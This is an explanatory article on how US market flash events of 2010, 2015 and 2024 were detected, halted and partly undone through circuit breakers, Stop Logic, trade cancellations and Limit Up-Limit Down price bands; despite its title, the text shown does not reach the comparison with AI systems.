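# What made market flash crashes possible to halt and undo, and whether automated AI systems share those conditions

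## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what was stopped and undone?

A flash event is a large price move that happens and mostly reverses within minutes, without news that would justify it. The best-known one, the Flash Crash, hit US share and futures markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indices that had already fallen that day dropped another 5 or 6% in a few minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as fast. A few hundred securities traded at absurd prices, some at one cent and some at $100,000. Near the bottom of the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the main US market in contracts on share indices, stopped trading in one of those contracts for five seconds. After the close, the stock exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades.

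So one body interrupted a fast automated failure while it was happening, and others later reversed some of its results. Understanding how they did this takes a little background on share trading and a closer look at what happened between 2:32 and 3:00 p.m.

Most of the detail comes from two joint reports by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the event, and the final *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) followed at the end of September. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints much of the final report's executive summary.

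### How shares and index futures trade

An exchange is a marketplace, now a computer system, that matches buyers with sellers. For each stock it keeps an order book, which lists standing offers to buy and to sell, each with a price and a number of shares. The highest price any buyer offers is the best bid, the lowest price any seller asks is the best offer, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader can add an offer to the book at a chosen price or send a market order, which trades immediately against the offers in the book, whatever their prices.

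Suppose the buy side of an order book has bids for 300 shares at $39.98, 500 shares at $39.95, and no more until a far lower price. A market order to sell 200 shares gets $39.98 for all of them, but a market order to sell 1,000 uses up both bids, and the last 200 shares sell at the next price down, however low. Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without much movement in the price, and the size of the orders waiting in the book is a rough measure of it.

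Many of the orders in the book come from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price through the day and earn the spread between them. By 2010, firms trading by computer on their own account did most of the market making in US shares. Many were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. Exchanges expected market makers to keep quoting on both sides, but a firm that wanted to step back could technically meet that duty with a stub quote, a price at which it did not intend to trade, such as a bid at a cent or an offer at $100,000. Stub quotes are harmless as long as the book also holds real orders at better prices, because those trade first.

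A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors use it to protect gains. The common form becomes a market order at that price, so in a falling market one triggered order can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and an index future is a contract on the value of a share index. The E-mini S&P 500, a contract on an index of 500 large companies, was by far the most active index future in the United States. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, put its share of the US market in stock index futures at about 80% in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange all day, and most ETFs track an index. The most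 important ETF here is SPY, which tracks the S&P 500.

The E-mini, SPY and the 500 shares all represent the same index, so their prices should move together, and arbitrageurs make sure they do. When the future gets cheap relative to the others, they buy it and sell SPY or a basket of the shares, which spreads a fall in the futures market to the share market within seconds.

### The afternoon in order

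Trading opened amid bad news from Europe and fears that Greece would default on its debts. Soon after 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5%, which was bad but not exceptional. But standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so any large sale would now move the price more.

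At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The regulators' report did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed. The program used a fixed rule rather than machine learning. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The whole sale took twenty minutes. When the company made a sale of this size within the preceding year, it used manual orders and several programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

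That rule was weak because volume can rise without any new buyers arriving. High-frequency traders were probably among the first to buy what the program sold, and together they built up about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs were buying it and selling SPY, so SPY also fell about 3%.

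In the fifteen seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up owning only about 200 more than before. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% to its low of 1,056. Over the thirteen minutes since the sale began, sellers with a longer-term reason to trade had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while buyers of the same kind had bought about 50,000.

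At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard in the CME's trading system stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds, to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, then rose to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. The fund company's program kept selling during the rise until about 2:51. The Dow had fallen to 9,872.57, almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but finished the day down 348 points.

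The sequence of events is clearer than how much blame the big sale deserves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report, blames the sale in its headline. The slides for *The Flash Crash*, which draw on trade-by-trade records of the E-mini, conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved as they had on the previous three days. Their most notable finding is a large, short-lived excess of sellers over buyers, which ended when longer-term buyers stepped in and pushed prices up. Both accounts can be true, and neither changes the order of events.

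The worst prices of the day appeared after the index had begun to recover. Many firms that made markets in individual shares had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 p.m. a large number of these programs stopped together. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to switch the programs back on. They later told investigators they had worried that the price data might be wrong, or that the exchanges might cancel some trades afterwards and leave the firm holding one half of a position it had thought balanced. Several feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms widened their spreads or offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market altogether. Brokers that normally filled retail customers' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead, where those orders competed for the little buying interest that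 remained.

Sell orders, many of them stop-loss orders from retail investors, now used up the real bids and reached the stub quotes. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had been worth nearly $40, fell from about $30 at 2:47:47 p.m. to one cent at 2:47:54. For a few seconds, Accenture traded at a cent and at more than $30 within the same second, and then the price recovered. ETFs were the worst-affected class of securities. One that tracked large growth companies traded at a hundredth of a cent. Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund followed the general fall and recovery quite closely until just before 2:55 p.m., ten minutes after the CME's pause, when its bids vanished and shares traded at 15 cents.

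These cases were a minority. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that about 86% of US-listed securities had a low for the day less than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, which the staffs treated as the last normal one. The other 14% fell further, and roughly 200 securities traded at almost nothing at some point. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98% of all shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 value. By about 3:00 p.m., most securities had returned to prices that the staffs regarded as sensible.

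After the close, the exchanges met with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. The CFTC and SEC staffs counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of them ETFs. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 of the trades. The New York Stock Exchange, which slows trading in a share after a sharp move, cancelled none. All but 300 of the cancelled trades took place at 2:45 p.m. or later, when the E-mini was at its low or already rising. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices, about 0.4% of the $56.7 billion traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m.

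### Stopping, cancelling and recovering

Accounts of the day often run together three things that work quite differently.

The first is a halt, a stop on trading or some other activity imposed by a body or rule that participants must obey. The CME's pause was a type of halt called a circuit breaker, because it started automatically when a measured quantity passed a preset limit. A halt stops only future trades, so every contract sold at 1,056 before the pause remained sold. The trading firms that switched off their own programs at 2:45 p.m. did not impose a halt, since everyone else could keep trading, and did, with fewer buyers in the market.

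Cancelling a trade, which traders also call breaking or busting it, means that the exchange declares it void after it has been executed. This can happen long after trading is over, and it always takes something from somebody. The person who bought Accenture for a cent, for example, loses the bargain. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing two weeks after the crash, Senator Jim Bunning objected that the cancellations rescued people from their own decision to use market orders.

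Price recovery is the return of prices to earlier levels through new trading. It cancels no trades, though it is the easiest of the three to mistake for a remedy. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, stood at about $62 at 2:40 p.m., traded as low as $39.37 at 2:47:15, and recovered within minutes. The $39.37 trade was 36% below the 2:40 price, short of the 60% threshold for cancellation, and the exchanges cancelled no trades in any of the 30 Dow companies. Anyone who sold at $39.37 was left with that price and gained nothing on those shares when the price recovered.

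## How did traders and exchanges know that prices had gone wrong?

After the close on 6 May 2010, the exchanges applied the same 60% cut-off to every security they traded, from shares in a consulting company to a fund of growth shares. They could do this because all of those securities trade in dollars. Everyone in a market states value in one common measure, the price, which economists call the numeraire. This lets people detect errors, rank them and compensate for them.

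If a share that normally trades at about $30 sells for one cent, anyone can see from the price that something is wrong, even without knowing what the company does. The price also shows the size of the error. The one-cent trade is 99.97% below the normal level, while Procter & Gamble's worst trade that afternoon was 36% below, so the exchanges could rank the two and draw a line between them. The price can also be used to work out how much would compensate the loser. Someone who sold 100 of those shares at a cent received $1 for shares worth $3,000 and is $2,999 short. That figure leaves out knock-on losses, such as those of a firm that had offset the trade with another one elsewhere, but both sides can calculate it and get the same answer.

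### A test that needs no cause

A computer can apply this kind of test with two numbers, the price of the trade and a reference price to compare it with. It divides the difference between them by the reference price and checks whether the result is at least 0.6. On 6 May the reference price was the price of the last trade at or before 2:40 p.m.

That calculation does not depend on why the price moved. A typing slip, a software fault, a false news report and an order book with no real bids can all produce a trade 60% out of line. This was lucky, because nobody knew the cause that evening. When the CFTC and SEC staffs published their preliminary findings twelve days later, they were still examining six hypotheses. They had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. If the exchanges had needed an explanation before they could cancel trades,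 the trades would have stood until the end of September.

The test cannot distinguish a wrong price from a correct but surprising one. If a company announces that its only drug does not work, its shares may really be worth 60% less a minute later. To tell the difference, people have to compare the price with something else, such as the news or the price of a related security.

ETFs made this comparison fairly easy on 6 May, because a fund that holds shares is worth roughly what those shares are worth. Mary Schapiro, then SEC chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that one large fund company saw 14 of its US share funds trade at 15 cents or less, while its US bond funds appeared to trade at reasonable prices. The shares inside the funds had mostly fallen by less than 10%, so the funds' prices had to be wrong.

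The 5 or 6% fall in the whole market was much harder to judge. The E-mini, SPY and the underlying shares had all fallen together, so comparing them did not show whether prices were wrong. Schapiro's argument that the fall was a failure of liquidity relied on the rebound, since US companies could hardly have lost and regained that much value in a few minutes. At 2:45 p.m. prices had not yet rebounded, so the trading firm staff who feared an unreported catastrophe had good reason to.

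### What the consolidated tape shows

Traders compare prices across the country using the consolidated tape, the public feed that combines trades and best quotes from all US stock-trading venues. The Stack explains that two main processors produce it, one for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the other for shares listed on Nasdaq. Each combines trades and quotes from every venue where its shares trade into a single stream, so a share listed in New York has one public record of its last price even if it trades on a dozen other exchanges.

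The tape shows the price and size of each trade and the best bid and offer, but leaves out most of the orders deeper in the book. On 6 May someone watching the tape could see that the best bid for Accenture was about $30, but not how little real buying interest lay between that bid and the stub quote at one cent. The tape also leaves out futures, so it did not show the collapse in standing offers to buy E-minis.

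Between 2 and 3 p.m. that day, the share markets produced more than 17 million trades, an average of about 4,700 a second. The tape's operators track its latency, the delay between a message arriving at the processor and leaving it. They publish the figures every quarter, according to a meeting summary from the UTP Plan (2024), the body responsible for the Nasdaq-listed shares. The delay is too short for a person to notice, but a trading program that can send orders within microseconds can detect it. Many firms that run such programs pay each exchange for a direct feed, which arrives sooner and includes the deeper orders.

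### Seeing the fall and explaining it

Anyone with a screen could see the fall as it happened, but explaining it took almost five months because the tape lacks some of the information needed. The tape shows that 500 shares traded at a certain price, but not who sold them, whether the seller was using a stop-loss order, or which other orders the same firm had cancelled a moment earlier.

The SEC's staff had to request those details from the exchanges and other firms in the market, each of which kept records in its own way. The preliminary report described the process of creating, formatting and collecting the data as neither standardised nor fully automated. Schapiro said the job involved billions of data elements. She compared it with the official study of the 1987 crash. On the key day of that crash, a little over 600 million shares in NYSE-listed companies traded, almost entirely on one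 or two markets. On 6 May 2010 the figure was 10.3 billion, across many venues.

The futures investigation went faster because E-minis trade on a single exchange, so the CME's records covered the whole market. About 250 firms had processed E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and CFTC staff started with the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers. Almost all of them had both bought and sold. One had only sold, and its sale was the large hedge that later became central to the official explanation. The preliminary report already described its trading. Having all the records in one place let investigators find the sale within twelve days, though it did not settle how much blame the sale deserved.

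### The consolidated audit trail

For the share market, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would follow each order from the moment a broker receives it until it trades or is withdrawn. Schapiro told the senators that her staff had been working on the proposal since the summer of 2009, before the Flash Crash made it urgent. She expected regulators to be able to see most of the data they needed in real time, and the rest within days rather than weeks.

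The database took much longer than she probably hoped. The SEC did not approve the exchanges' plan for it until 15 November 2016 (SEC, 2024). The finished system was also slower than the one she described, as its processor delivered a first version of the links between related records by noon on the day after trading. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have included the E-mini sale of 6 May.

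The SEC has since cut the system back to save money. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*, a summary of the order, lists the main changes:

- The operator may delete all data older than three years, and some kinds sooner, which could save up to $32 million a year in cloud hosting.
- It will produce the next-day links only when a regulator asks for them, saving $2 million to $3 million a year.
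- A smaller database replaces the one that held customer and account information, saving up to $13 million a year. Regulators can still follow a customer through an anonymised code, but brokers no longer have to report the identifiers of large traders to the system.
- Any change that would materially raise operating costs needs the SEC's approval, with exceptions for maintenance, security and savings.

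The SEC rejected one proposed cost cut, which would have let the operator stop reprocessing records that arrive more than about four days late. It decided that saving $1.5 million to $2 million was not worth the damage to the data.

Most of these changes do little to hinder the reconstruction of another crash like that of 6 May 2010. That investigation took five months, so three years is ample, and an investigator can ask for the links. The loss of the large-trader identifiers matters more, because finding large traders was one of the slow parts in 2010. Schapiro said that this often took weeks or longer with the tools of the time. More changes may follow. *New Exchange Joins Volatility Squad*, a PRIA page that tracks federal regulation, lists an SEC request for views on the audit trail and other data sources, with comments due by 22 June 2026.

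A better audit trail helps investigators after the event, but it doesn't help a trader or an exchange decide within seconds whether a price is wrong. That decision depends on the reference price, and on at least two mornings since 2010 the reference prices were wrong.

### 24 August 2015: reference prices out of date

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff research note, describes how the usual guides to the market's level were missing around the 9:30 a.m. opening. The E-mini had already fallen 5%, the most its overnight rules allowed, and the CME paused it from 9:25 to 9:30. Then many NYSE-listed shares opened late, because the exchange uses human judgment in its opening process on volatile days. According to the note's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the NYSE had opened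 only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45.

Those shares were already trading on other exchanges, and the tape reported their prices. But the company that calculates the S&P 500 generally uses trades from each share's listing exchange. Until about 9:42, the published index was therefore based partly on Friday's closing prices, because the NYSE had not yet opened some shares.

| Measure of the same 500 shares | Largest fall from Friday's close |
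|---|---|
| Published S&P 500 index | 5.2% |
| E-mini future | 7% |
| SPY | 7.8% |
| SPY's holdings, valued at live trade prices | 8% |

This mattered because a circuit breaker halts the whole share market when the published index has fallen 7%. The published index was several minutes out of date, so the breaker did not start. Live prices would have triggered it, since the shares in the fund were down 8% at their lowest. Whether a halt would have helped that morning is a separate question.

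Individual shares and funds had a different problem, because the reference price itself could be wrong. By 2015, exchanges let each security trade only within a band around a reference price, and paused trading if the price stayed at the edge of the band. The first reference price of the day was normally the first trade on the listing exchange. If a security opened there without a trade, the rules used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which could be very far apart early in the morning. If a fund worth $40 had an early bid of $10 and an offer of $42, its reference price would be $26, and a trade at $40 would look more than 50% too high.

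This was a common fault. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Tenth Amendment* (2016) reports data from the exchanges, not limited to 24 August, showing that most pauses occurred in securities that had opened without a trade. The exchanges calculated that they could have avoided the majority by using the previous day's closing price to set the bands instead. The SEC approved that change in April 2016. It is an improvement for an ordinary morning, but on a morning like 24 August the previous close is the same stale price that kept the S&P 500 index too high.

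The bands produced 1,278 pauses that day, and 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, which drew on the staff note. The other 80% of these products had no pauses. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that about 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The way the reference price is calculated may explain this. After the opening, it is an average of trades over the last five minutes, so it follows a falling price down. When the price then returns to a sensible level, it is far above that average, and the recovery itself can trigger a pause.

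The late openings don't explain everything. Nadig points to QQQ, a large fund that tracks 100 companies listed on Nasdaq. All of those companies opened on time, yet QQQ still fell as far below the value of its holdings as a big S&P 500 fund did. Thin order books must have played a part. In the opening minutes, the orders waiting near the best price for exchange-traded products were more than 90% below their normal level, while trading volume was several times higher than usual. Some of the fall was also real, as SPY closed 4.2% down, so there was no moment like 2:40 p.m. in 2010 whose prices everyone could treat as the last normal ones.

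### 3 June 2024: the tape itself at fault

The failure on 3 June 2024 started in the tape, the system that reports stock quotes and trades. At about 9:50 a.m., the Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, fell from about $622,000 each to about $185 in a few seconds. The NYSE quickly halted trading in them.

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which oversees the tape for NYSE-listed shares, also publishes their price bands. In a statement quoted in Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes*, the CTA said it had a problem with the bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. that might have come from a new software release. It fixed the problem by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old version. The Lewiston Tribune (2024) put the number of securities possibly affected at 40, and an NYSE update quoted by FTF News put it at 49.

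Bad price bands explain why nothing stopped a trade at $185, but they do not really explain why anyone sold at that price, since removing a lower limit does not push a price down. Joe Saluzzi, a trader whose objection Markets Media reprinted, said that day that the explanation did not make sense, because a sale at $185 should first have used up all the better bids in the book. The CTA's statement does not address this objection.

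People could see that the price was absurd without the bands. A holder can convert one Berkshire Class A share into 1,500 Class B shares, so at $622,000 for a Class A share, each Class B share was worth about $415. The CTA did not list the Class B shares among those affected. At $185, a Class A share cost less than half as much as one of the 1,500 Class B shares it could be exchanged for.

The exchange's staff had more trouble with the pauses. A pause normally meant that a price had moved too far, but that morning it could equally mean that the band was wrong. The NYSE said it was working out which pauses had come from faulty bands and which from correct ones before it considered cancelling any trades.

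Fortune (2024) reported that the NYSE cancelled every Berkshire Class A trade at or below $603,718.30. That figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, which suggests that the exchange measured from a price just before the fault. With a sound reference price, it could identify bad trades by their percentage distance from that price, as exchanges had done in 2010.

However, according to Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, the NYSE did not cancel the trades until nearly 4 p.m. The tape kept showing a last price of about $185 until the shares reopened at about 11:36 a.m. Galik runs Interactive Brokers, whose customers were among those who lost money, so he has an interest in blaming the exchange, but his account of the sequence is detailed. During the halt, many small investors saw the $185 price and sent market orders to buy, presumably expecting to pay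 about that much. There were too few sellers to match these orders, so the shares reopened at $648,000, about 4% above their level before the fault. They reached $741,971.39 within 98 seconds, then fell by more than $100,000 in seconds.

The bands were working by then, but they didn't stop any of these trades. Berkshire's band was 10% either side of the reference price, which after a reopening is an average of only the few trades since. If the reference price started at $648,000, the upper limit was about $712,800. For a trade at $741,971 to be inside the band, the reference price must have climbed to at least $674,500 in under two minutes, so the band rose with the prices it was meant to limit. The peak was 19% above the $622,390 implied by the NYSE's own cut-off.

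Interactive Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the high trades as well, but they refused, saying their rules did not allow them to review trades inside the published bands. Galik estimated that traders, brokers, the NYSE and the NYSE affiliate that runs the tape's computers lost tens of millions of dollars, including compensation that the NYSE and the affiliate paid to some firms.

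## Who could stop trading, and how did a stop work?

The five-second pause in the E-mini on 6 May 2010 took effect without traders' agreement, and none of them could opt out. Between 2 and 3 p.m., nearly 7,000 accounts bought the contract and about as many sold it, according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC staffs. All their orders went to one computer system at the CME, so trading stopped when that system stopped matching buyers with sellers.

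Shares had no single system like this. The same share traded on several exchanges and inside brokers' own systems, so stopping it required a rule that all of them followed. Such a rule existed in 2010, but at the time of day when the crash happened, it could have halted trading only if prices had fallen about twice as far as they did.

### Where the authority comes from

US law requires a stock exchange to register with the SEC, write rules that keep trading fair and orderly, and punish members who break them. FINRA has similar duties towards brokers, and its rules cover their off-exchange trades. These bodies, known as self-regulatory organisations, file their rules with the SEC, which approves the significant ones before they take effect. Futures exchanges file theirs with the CFTC, and can either ask for approval or certify that a rule complies with the law.

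Exchange rules bind traders because they need access to the exchange. Only members can send orders to an exchange directly, and a member that ignores a halt risks a fine, suspension or expulsion. Everyone else must trade through a member, on that member's terms. At the CME, firms that give customers direct access to the trading system can set a credit limit for each customer, which the system enforces automatically. In April 2010, just before the crash, the CME required its members to use these controls. Member firms could therefore stop a single customer without the exchange having to halt the whole market.

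Regulators can also intervene. The CFTC can use emergency powers to order specific steps if it thinks a futures exchange is not acting as it should. The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days, and can stop all share trading for up to 90 days if the President does not object. These powers suit a suspected fraud or a national emergency, but a crash that takes a few minutes is over before a commission can meet. The stops that matter in a flash event are therefore the ones that exchanges have already written into their rules and software.

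### Stop Logic, step by step

The CME's Stop Logic guards against cascades of stop-loss orders. After a trade, it calculates which waiting stop-loss orders the new price would trigger and where the price would end up if they all executed. If that would take the price outside a permitted range, the system stops matching orders before the cascade can run. For the E-mini, the range was six points either side of the market price.

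Suppose the last trade was at 1,060. That price triggers stop-loss orders for 400 contracts, and filling them would use up all the bids down to 1,057. A price of 1,057 would trigger orders for another 600, and filling those would take the price to 1,053. That is seven points below the last trade, so the system pauses and none of the 1,000 contracts are sold.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but the system completed no trades, as CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains. For the E-mini, the pause lasted five seconds in the main trading day and ten seconds at other times. The system then checked whether the next trade would be within six points of the last one. If so, trading resumed; if not, the market waited another five seconds.

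On 6 May the pause was triggered at 2:45:27 p.m., when several traders sold 1,100 contracts in half a second and the price fell 12.75 points. The spread, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. The pause began a second later. Enough orders arrived in the first five seconds for trading to reopen without extending the pause, and 1,753 contracts then traded at 1,056.75, slightly above the low of 1,056.

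Stop Logic did not prevent the 12.75-point drop itself, which was more than twice the permitted range. It limits only the further fall that waiting stop-loss orders would cause, and ordinary selling can still push the price down as far as the bids allow. To limit that selling, the CME's system rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and any order to sell at more than 12 points below the last price. A stop-loss order in the E-mini also carried a lowest acceptable price, three points below its trigger unless the trader chose another. The common type of stop-loss order in shares had no minimum price, so some of those orders were filled at one cent.

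The order limits alone were not enough because they moved with the market. If the price fell ten points, the lowest price at which traders could enter a sell order fell ten points too. The CFTC and SEC staffs noted that, without Stop Logic, the limits would have kept moving down until the market reached a new balance, possibly after every waiting stop-loss order had gone through.

The pause was also routine. The CME had built Stop Logic for contracts that hardly anyone traded at night. Between 2007 and 6 May 2010 it paused share-index futures 29 times, including 14 times in the E-mini. Of the 29 pauses, 18 came in 2008. On 6 May it also paused the CME's yen and pound futures. Traders therefore had reason to know what a pause meant and that it would end within seconds.

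### Why five seconds cost so little

An order is a message stored in a computer, so a five-second pause does not harm it, and its owner can withdraw it during the pause if conditions have changed. Nothing physical decays or crashes while the matching system is idle, and traders who already hold contracts keep them. A stop is safe if the stopped state does not itself cause serious harm, and pausing an order book comes close to the ideal case.

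A stop still does some harm, and the harm grows with time. A fund that needs to sell cannot, and a firm that has bought one half of an offsetting pair may be unable to sell the other. Lee, Cheng and Koh point out in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* that shares kept trading during the five-second futures halt, so the link between futures and share prices would have broken for that time. Five seconds of this is tolerable, but an afternoon would not be, because many firms use futures to protect themselves against falls in the shares they hold.

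CME Group went further in a statement the day after the regulators' final report, crediting the pause with the rally that followed. The exchange had an interest in that explanation, because it was asking regulators to require similar safeguards in every market. The rally came after the pause, which is consistent with CME's claim but doesn't prove it.

### One exchange slowed and the others carried on

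The New York Stock Exchange also had an automatic safeguard that, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, no other exchange used. When a share's price reached a trigger level, which the exchange called a liquidity replenishment point, the NYSE briefly switched that share from automatic matching to a manual auction so that more buyers or sellers could arrive.

The slowdown was weak because it applied only to the NYSE. While it lasted, nobody could trade immediately against the price the exchange displayed, and the rules let other venues bypass that price. Sellers who wanted to trade quickly could send their orders to another exchange, and on a day like 6 May many of those sellers were computer programs.

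People who studied the day disagree about whether the slowdown helped. CME Group argued four days later that orders diverted from the NYSE had gone to venues with fewer buyers, where prices kept falling. Lee and colleagues, who simulated the crash on computers, also thought the slowdown might have driven buyers away when the market most needed them. More broadly, they argued that safeguards that start at different times in different markets can make a crash worse.

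The opposite view is that the slowdown brought in buyers, who then absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported both views in May 2010 without choosing between them. The NYSE believed that its mechanism had really helped, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*.

CME Group supported its case with the times at which the NYSE slowed trading in three large companies, and two of them fit. The NYSE slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m., and P&G's shares reached their low on one or more other venues 83 seconds later. It slowed Accenture at 2:46:10, and the one-cent trades came 104 seconds after that. The third slowdown, in the manufacturer 3M, cannot have caused that company's lowest price, because CME Group's own time for the slowdown is 2:50:36, more than four minutes after the low.

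The record of cancelled trades does not settle the question either. The NYSE cancelled no trades, which suggests that prices on the exchange itself never went wildly wrong, but that could be because its auctions attracted buyers or because they pushed sell orders elsewhere. It seems fairly safe to say that slowing a share on some venues but not others did harm, since a seller would have had nowhere faster to go if every venue had slowed it at the same moment. Schapiro also said that differing rules across the exchanges had made the disruption worse.

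Exchanges also stopped sending orders to each other that afternoon. An SEC rule known as Rule 611 generally prevents an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, so exchanges pass orders between themselves. If one of them repeatedly takes longer than a second to respond, another can declare "self-help" and stop passing orders to it. SEC (2010) slides list four such declarations against NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that belonged to the same company as the NYSE:

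- Nasdaq at 2:37 p.m.
- Nasdaq OMX BX at 2:39 p.m.
- BATS at 2:49 p.m.
- NSX at 2:51 p.m.

NYSE Arca was the main exchange for almost all ETFs, so the CFTC and SEC staffs asked whether the declarations had cut these funds off from buyers. The later two declarations came after the market as a whole had started to recover, so they cannot explain its fall. They could have affected particular funds, though, since Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund did not reach its low until 2:55 p.m. The staffs had not settled the question when they published their preliminary findings.

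Rule 611 may not last. A 2026 document in the Federal Register argues for abolishing it, partly because exchanges now have much faster links than when the SEC adopted the rule. Separate rules govern the market's halts.

### The market-wide breaker that could not start

In 2010, US markets did have a stop that covered every venue. It dated from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow lost almost 23% in one day. The next day, exchanges stopped trading in many individual shares, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. The Brady Report, the official study of the crash, treated these stops as unplanned circuit breakers. It argued that a market under enough pressure will stop anyway, so it is better to plan the stop in advance and make it the same everywhere.

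The exchanges adopted common circuit breakers in October 1988. A fall of 250 points in the Dow would stop all US share trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. Futures exchanges took part as well, and the CME stops its share-index futures if the NYSE declares a market-wide halt.

The limits were set in points, so as the Dow rose, each limit represented a smaller percentage fall. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the index. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, prices dropped quickly, and at 3:30 the fall reached 550 points, which closed the market half an hour early. Regulators and exchanges generally agreed that the Dow's loss of only about 7% did not justify closing early.

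The exchanges responded by making halts rarer. From 1998 the limits were falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the exchanges reduced halts late in the day so that the market could close normally. At or after 2:30 p.m., a 10% fall would not stop trading, but a 20% fall would close the market until the next morning.

These rules were in force on 6 May 2010. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, just short of the first limit. But the steep part of the fall came after 2:30 p.m., when that limit no longer applied, so trading would have continued even if the Dow had dropped another two percentage points. Exchanges had written the rule to avoid another early closing like the one in 1997, and under it a fall of less than 20% in the last 90 minutes of the day did not trigger a halt.

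Afterwards even the NYSE's operators said market-wide breakers could prevent a repeat, according to WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. Regulators took up the idea across the whole market, starting with individual shares.

### Pauses in single shares

In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, under rules that the exchanges and FINRA had submitted. If a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every venue. The SEC (2010) said the pause was meant to attract new trading interest and establish a reasonable price. The rule first covered only S&P 500 companies. In September the SEC extended it to the roughly 1,000 large companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some ETFs.

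Starting with the S&P 500 was quick, but the June rule covered no ETFs, the securities that had needed help most.

The design was also flawed because a pause began only after the price had moved 10%, so the trade that triggered it could itself be at a terrible price. If a market order used up the last real bid for a $40 share and reached a stub quote at one cent, the share sold for one cent before trading paused. Futures exchanges had long used price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price. The CFTC and SEC staffs noted in 2010 that shares had no such limits.

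### Limit Up-Limit Down

The permanent replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, brought price limits to shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes the design. Each share has a band around its reference price, and no venue may complete a trade outside the band. The limits are easy to calculate:

- Lower limit = reference price × (1 − band percentage)
- Upper limit = reference price × (1 + band percentage)

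Shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and some heavily traded ETFs, have a 5% band, while other securities have a 10% band. Both percentages double around the opening and the close, when prices normally move more.

A share with a reference price of $40 and a 5% band can trade only between $38 and $42. If a large sale uses up all the bids above $38, the rest of the sale cannot go through at $37, let alone at one cent, so it waits at $38. If buyers take the waiting shares or the seller withdraws the order within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which every other venue must observe.

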